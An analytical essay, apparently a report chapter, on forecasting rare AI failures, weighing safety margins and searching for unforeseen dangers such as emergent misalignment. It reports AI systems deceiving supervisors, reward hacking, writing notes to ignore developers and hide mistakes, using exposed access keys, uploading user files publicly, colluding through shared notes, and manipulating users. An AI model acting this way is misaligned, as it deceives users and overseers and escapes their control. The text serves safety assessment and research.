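A tester who tried each of the first thousand prompts once would almost certainly see no harmful answer, but the first two rows are enough to forecast the last two. Harm can also come from many prompts that are each very unlikely to produce it. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

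Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on prompts that ask Claude models how to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Forecasts of the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these experiments measured how likely the model was to produce one particular harmful sentence. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, they sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. The method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time in 75% of those cases.

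A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten can help distinguish a remote possibility of failure from a near certainty, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty about the cases in between. Jones and colleagues extrapolated to at most a thousand times as many prompts, all of the same kind as the originals, whereas real attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found much larger errors with the same method. They measured the probability that a model begins its reply with an offensive word when given real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic. With only 44 prompts in the test, the true risk of the worst prompt was 8 to 46 times the forecast for six sizes of Qwen3 and 5 to 246 times the forecast for five sizes of Google's Gemma 3. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

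Each factor is the median error at the number of deployed prompts where that model's forecast was worst, so the factors overstate the typical error. The test was also very small, and an offensive first word is far less serious than a catastrophe. But all eleven models erred in the dangerous direction, and Schwarzer and Niekum's explanation would also apply to serious failures. If the riskiest prompts are rare and the test happens to include none of them, the line describes only the ordinary prompts. In one of their experiments, optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. At that rate, a random test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none, while 891 prompts from users have a 94% chance of containing at least one.

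One proposal is to fine-tune the model so that its worst failures follow the line used to forecast them. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On toxic prompts, the first attempts ruined the models' ordinary replies, and a gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The largest model trained this way had 8 billion parameters, so a frontier developer can't yet rely on the method and should widen the safety margin instead. For example, a forecast of 0.1% for the worst prompt would become 4.6% after allowing for a 46-fold error.

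Testers can also look for rare failures directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, in which testers steer a copy of the model towards harmful answers and then correct for the steering. If the steered copy gives an answer 10,000 times as often as the ordinary model, testers give that answer a weight of one ten-thousandth. This takes far fewer samples than waiting for the ordinary model to fail, and it could supply the probabilities that the forecasting method needs. But Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test, for instance if the model is an agent that can act on real systems.

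Whichever method a developer uses before release, it can keep updating the forecast afterwards with the prompts users send, including new kinds of prompts as they appear. The highest elicitation probability so far shows how close the model has come to a failure.

### Weighing wide margins against narrow ones

A wide margin makes a developer pay for safeguards before it needs them. In the invented risk register, the cyber capability had a 10% chance of arriving early, which raised the chance of a catastrophe from 1.67% to 5%. Suppose that safeguards cost $20 million a month, including lost sales, and that a margin wider by seven months would reduce the 5% to 1.67%. If the capability arrives on schedule, the company spends an unnecessary $140 million. The expected waste is therefore

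0.9 × $140 million = $126 million,

and the chance of a catastrophe falls by 0.1 × 3.33%, or a third of a percentage point. The wider margin is worth its cost if a catastrophe would do more than about $38 billion of damage. If the chance of an early arrival is 40%, the figure drops to about $6 billion.

By this calculation, the wide margin is well worth its cost if the harm would reach hundreds of billions of dollars, the scale in OpenAI's framework, but not if it would be $1 billion, the minimum in California's law. The figures are invented, but they show that the chance of an early arrival matters as much as the cost of the safeguards. They also include damage to everyone. A company that expects to pay for only a small part of that damage will prefer a narrower margin than the public would, which is a reason for regulators to help set the margin.

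Repeated false alarms may also lead staff to stop taking alerts seriously. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it might have to apply stronger safeguards for a substantial period to models that were not demonstrably close to a threshold, because it couldn't rule the danger out.

Competition strengthens the case for narrow margins. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company commits to delaying a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The argument from competition applies much more to long pauses than to testing or developing safeguards early, which need not delay a developer much.

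A wide margin is disruptive mainly when a developer treats every alert as a reason to stop. When a model reaches the alert level, the developer can instead begin testing monthly and building safeguards. It can then restrict access to the model if the next test shows further growth, and delay a release only if a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready. Because the first steps are less disruptive, the developer can set the alert level low enough to allow for a model that reaches the threshold seven months early.

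## Searching for dangers that are on no list

A developer can set an alert level only for a capability that somebody has named. The strong version of the claim about emergence depends on capabilities and behaviours so unlike anything on the list that no tester would think to check for them. A residual entry in the register records that such dangers may exist, but not where to look for them. The best-documented example, from 2025, was a change in models' behaviour rather than a gain in capability.

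### A result that experts did not expect

Researchers call a model misaligned when it acts against the intentions or values of the people it is supposed to serve. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which *Nature* published in revised form in January 2026, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 short programming exchanges. In each, a user asks for help with code, and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw.

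The researchers then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave malicious advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. The results show that the behaviour exists, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the questions themselves.

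Two comparisons helped to narrow down the cause. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned. Neither did one trained on the same flawed code in exchanges where the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect. It seems to have mattered that the assistant was harming users without their knowledge.

Betley and colleagues came across the effect while studying whether models can describe their own tendencies. Turner and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a survey of experts before publication showed the result to be highly unexpected. This is good evidence of surprise because the experts gave their views before hindsight could bias them.

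A conventional safety test that checked only for refusals could easily have missed the problem. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes in its review of this research that a model with emergent misalignment can still refuse direct requests for harmful help while giving worse answers to open questions.

Many lists of AI risks already included misalignment in general, but no entry would have led a tester to fine-tune a model on flawed code and then ask it about ruling the world. This kind of path to misalignment was therefore unforeseen, although the resulting harms, bad advice and deception, were familiar.

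GPT-4o could presumably already write such answers when prompted, however, so the fine-tuning changed what the model tended to do and did not create an emergent capability. Turner and colleagues produced the same effect in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. It appeared in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and an adapter (a small add-on to the network) of the simplest possible kind was enough to cause it. The effect set in abruptly during fine-tuning.

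*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) later tested three models, each fine-tuned on one of these kinds of bad advice, with 168 questions from outside the subject of their training. Each model answered every question eight times, and 26.8% of the medical model's answers were misaligned, compared with 34.5% for the financial model and 27.3% for the sports model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. So the effect is at least partly predictable now that people know about it, but nobody had thought to look for it earlier, when anyone could have found it in a small model.

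### Reasoning about behaviour in advance

Two years before this discovery, Steinhardt tried to predict which unwanted behaviours would emerge. His essay *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* relies on two principles. The first is his rule that models tend to gain abilities that would lower their loss. The second is that, with larger models and better data, "simpler heuristics will tend to get replaced by more complex heuristics." A heuristic here is a rule of thumb that a model has learned, such as answering a question directly instead of reasoning through it first.

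Steinhardt applied these principles to models that developers train on ratings from human supervisors. He defined deception as misleading the supervisor instead of doing the task, because this earns an equal or better rating. The definition doesn't require any intent on the model's part. He then showed why deception might appear suddenly. Suppose that a good honest answer gets 6 out of 7, a deceptive answer gets 6.5 if the supervisor doesn't notice, and one that the supervisor catches gets 1. If p is the chance of going unnoticed, deception pays when

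6.5p + 1(1 − p) > 6, or p > 10/11 ≈ 91%.

A model that could fool the supervisor 90% of the time would have no incentive to try, but one that could do it 92% of the time would have an incentive to try every time. Steinhardt expected the real change to be smoother, because some questions are easier to cheat on than others.

Steinhardt was also concerned about optimization, by which he meant choosing from a wide range of actions according to their long-term results. A model that considers more actions is more likely to find one that scores well without doing what the developer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. He thought it more than 50% likely that deception and optimization would both lead to reward hacking in future models.

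Steinhardt imagined a model that gets a better rating for citing an outside source, so it opens fake accounts on a web forum, posts the answer there and links to it. OpenAI disclosed a very similar case in September 2026. An agent had worked out an answer with computer code and then, ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026) reports, uploaded a file to the public internet so that it would have an online source to cite. Unlike that agent, Steinhardt's model was supporting a supervisor's false belief. OpenAI also disclosed that models had written themselves instructions to invent missing data and hide mistakes, which fits Steinhardt's definition of deception if it earned them better ratings.

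Steinhardt's method would probably have missed other behaviours. An unreleased OpenAI model inserted instructions into its own working notes telling it to disregard its normal constraints, and OpenAI found no obvious gain in reward that would explain this. A forecaster who asks only what training rewards would have no reason to expect it. It is harder to judge whether the method would have predicted emergent misalignment. Steinhardt did warn of something close, that prompts could bring out harmful personas in language models, but he didn't suggest that training on bad code could do so.

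The essay therefore shows that careful reasoning can put some behaviours on the list years early, in enough detail for someone to write a test. But it gave no dates, so its main forecast would have been hard to disprove. We also remember it partly because it turned out well, so a fair assessment of the method would have to include similar essays that failed.

### What the searches have found

Besides reasoning about dangers in advance, researchers have to observe what models do. The simplest method is open-ended testing, in which testers explore a model without a fixed set of questions and follow up anything odd. Researchers found emergent misalignment in roughly this way. The results depend heavily on the testers' curiosity and time, and two teams that spend a week with the same model may find quite different things.

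In automated auditing, models do part of the testing. In Anthropic's tool Petri, released in October 2025, one model simulates the users and software that the tested model interacts with, and another grades the transcripts. A person only has to write a short description of each situation. Anthropic tested 14 frontier models in 111 such situations. Some tried to report wrongdoing by the fictional organisation they worked for, even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Automation allows far more conversations than human testers could hold, but people still choose the situations, and an auditing model may have the same blind spots as the model it tests.

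In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first, so that problems appear while few people are exposed to them. Microsoft did this with its Bing chatbot in February 2023. Some users held much longer conversations than Microsoft had planned for, and the chatbot, whose internal name was Sydney, became hostile. Steinhardt's essay cites one exchange in which it tried to manipulate a user into believing that the year was 2022, and another in which it called a user a threat. Microsoft soon limited conversations to five turns. However, a small group of users won't reveal every problem, especially harms that require rare skills or very large numbers of people.

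Monitoring continues the search while a model is training or in use. In OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, the company described six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour and promised to publish more. The EU's Code of Practice has a long list of things that could give rise to systemic risk, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, and most of the six cases have some counterpart on it:

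| What the models did | Nearest entry in the Code |
|---|---|
| Added instructions to their own summaries to ignore the developer | Evading human oversight |
| Told themselves to hide mistakes from the user | Deception |
| Used someone else's exposed access key, then made up the data they couldn't get | Lawlessness, misinformation |
| Uploaded users' files to public sites without asking, in one case to create a citation | Obscuring sources of information |
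| Left notes for other training runs in an internal software store | Colluding with other AI models |
| Passed a spreadsheet to one another through a public site | No close match |

These entries are broad. A tester wouldn't know from the word "deception" to read the summaries that a model writes for itself during a long task. So although almost all of the cases belong to a known family, several look unforeseen at the level of detail a tester needs. None of the cases caused a catastrophe. OpenAI traced the spreadsheet case partly to a faulty setup that kept the agents from opening one another's files.

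The reports also show how long a search can take. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian news report, the model told itself to ignore its developers on 18 July, and OpenAI discovered this 22 days later. OpenAI found only 27 such summaries and called the behaviour extremely rare. The main incident with the access key took ten days to discover.

Once a developer knows about a behaviour, it can measure how often that behaviour occurs. Mediafax reports that OpenAI's monitoring found instructions to conceal something in 2.15% of the summaries it checked from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% of those from the training of GPT-6 Astra. The rate was about an eighth as high for Astra, the more capable model, so this behaviour didn't simply increase with capability. The comparison doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI may have changed the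 training, and the monitoring may have caught a smaller share of the cases in Astra.

OpenAI warned that its six reports of AI misalignment incidents don't show how often misalignment occurs and don't cover every case it knows about, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. In 2026, AI agents got into several outside organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI acknowledged some of those incidents only after others had reported them publicly. An assessor who relies on a developer's own disclosures will therefore get an incomplete picture.

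Fortune (2026) reported in September that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, although the EU's AI Act may require it to report serious ones to the authorities. Public reports help people search for unlisted dangers because once one company reports a behaviour, every other company can add it to its own list.

### What one model alone doesn't show

Two of OpenAI's six cases involved agents exchanging information with other agents, which testing a single agent could not have revealed. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report by more than 40 researchers, had warned that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact with one another. It describes three ways groups of agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict,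 and agents that are supposed to compete, for instance in a market, may collude.

The report also discusses "emergent agency", which means abilities or goals that a group has and none of its members has alone. This is emergence in the older sense, as when a termite colony builds a mound that no single termite could. Among AI systems, one program might plan chemical research, a second predict the properties of molecules and a third work out how to make them. Each could pass a safety test because its abilities are narrow, while the combination could design dangerous substances. Goals can arise in the same way. Moderation programs on a social network might together shift users' political views, even if each is designed only to keep users engaged or remove unpopular posts.

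These examples are hypothetical. Hammond and colleagues acknowledged that their discussion of emergent agency was speculative and that they knew of no case among advanced AI agents. In a modest case disclosed by OpenAI, its agents read the notes that other training runs had left in the software store and used them to improve their own answers. OpenAI is concerned that this could let an agent benefit from more computation than its developers intended.

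When agents can share what they find, one agent's rare success can spread to the whole group. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way around some restriction. A tester who runs it 20 times will probably never see it succeed, but if a developer runs a thousand copies, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. The restriction still holds for nearly all the others unless the successful copy can leave them a note, in which case all of them can get around it.

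Communication can also invalidate test results. Calculations of how rare a failure could be usually assume that each run is independent. If agents can read notes from earlier runs, a hundred runs may provide much less evidence than a hundred independent trials would. OpenAI recognises that its own evaluations are open to this problem.

Hammond and colleagues point out that groups of AI agents are difficult to test, because running many copies of a frontier model is expensive and a test environment realistic enough for the results to apply to the outside world is hard to build. They suggest starting with smaller groups or weaker agents. This is a sensible first step, but small groups may lack the behaviour a tester is looking for, just as small models may lack capabilities that emerge in larger ones.

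### The duty to search under the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice sets out how developers should look for risks beyond the four it specifies. Signatories must list risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic", starting from five very broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must also consider information from the EU's AI Office and what they know about the model and similar ones, including any serious incidents and near misses. They then examine the nature and possible sources of each risk and decide which ones count as systemic.

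A separate measure requires signatories' evaluations to include open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". The measure belongs to the part of the Code on analysing risks that a developer has already identified, and its stated purpose is to improve the understanding of "the systemic risk" in question. A developer could therefore comply while limiting its open-ended testing to cyber offence and the other risks on its list. Any surprising findings would still have to go into the next round of risk identification.

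The definition of systemic risk also narrows the search, because it covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. Emergent misalignment occurs in tiny models, so a developer could argue that it falls outside the definition, although a misaligned frontier model would clearly be a concern under loss of control.

Defenders of a separate class need a precaution that only unlisted dangers would justify, and open-ended testing is the best candidate. But the Code requires it for listed risks too, with good reason, since a tester who explores freely may just as easily find a new form of cyberattack. Unlisted dangers add a reason to spend some of the testing time outside every known category. When the European Commission published the Code, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter raised a similar concern about the regulator. They wrote that nobody at the AI Office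 had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development for new trends, and they recommended a unit for this purpose.

### Telling a thorough search from a poor one

Finding nothing is reassuring only if the search would probably have found something that was there. Let π be the chance, before the search, that a model has a serious unlisted danger, and s the chance that the search finds it if it exists. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that the danger exists is

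π(1 − s) / (1 − πs).

If π, the chance before the search that an unlisted danger exists, is 20% and the search would catch half of such dangers, finding nothing lowers the chance to 11%. If the search would catch nine in ten, the chance falls to 2.4%. If it would catch only one in ten, the chance is still 18%, so the assessor has learned almost nothing.

Nobody knows s for a danger that nobody has described. One way to estimate it is to hide a known fault in a model and see whether searchers find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic and its collaborators trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find the fault without telling them what to look for. Three teams succeeded. The fourth team, which failed, could talk to the model but had no access to its parameters or training data. Four teams are too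 few to give a reliable rate, and deliberately hidden faults are probably easier to find than real surprises, because a person had to think of them first.

Assessors can also estimate how many strange behaviours remain undiscovered by comparing the results of two teams that search separately. Suppose one team finds 10 and the other finds 8, with 2 in common. The second team found 2 of the first team's 10, so it seems to catch about a fifth of all such behaviours. Its 8 would then be a fifth of a total of about 40. The teams have found 16 between them, which leaves around 24. If they had found 7 in common, the estimated total would be 11 or 12, and they would already have found 11. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that all behaviours are equally easy to find. In practice, teams tend to notice the same obvious behaviours, so the real number left is usually higher than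 the estimate.

The searchers' access to the model also matters. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the Code's rules on external testing. Qualified outside evaluators must assess the model unless it is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one or the developer can't find any evaluators after reasonable efforts. They should have access to things like the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. That version matters because safeguards can hide behaviour from testers that a determined user would later bring out. Evaluators also need enough time to design their own tests, which may delay a release.

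A model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. The Code's definition of deception includes this, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code requires developers to minimise it during evaluations. Searchers can partly check for it by looking for behaviours that monitoring often finds in real use but that are absent from the tests.

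No search of the original GPT-4o would have found emergent misalignment, because it appeared only after someone fine-tuned the model. If customers can fine-tune a model, connect it to new tools or run it in large groups, the search has to include examples of each. An assessor should ask the developer which versions and uses the search left out, how many hours its testers spent without a set list of questions, and what share of hidden faults they found. The assessor should also examine past surprises, particularly how long each one went unnoticed and whether the developer or an outsider found it first.
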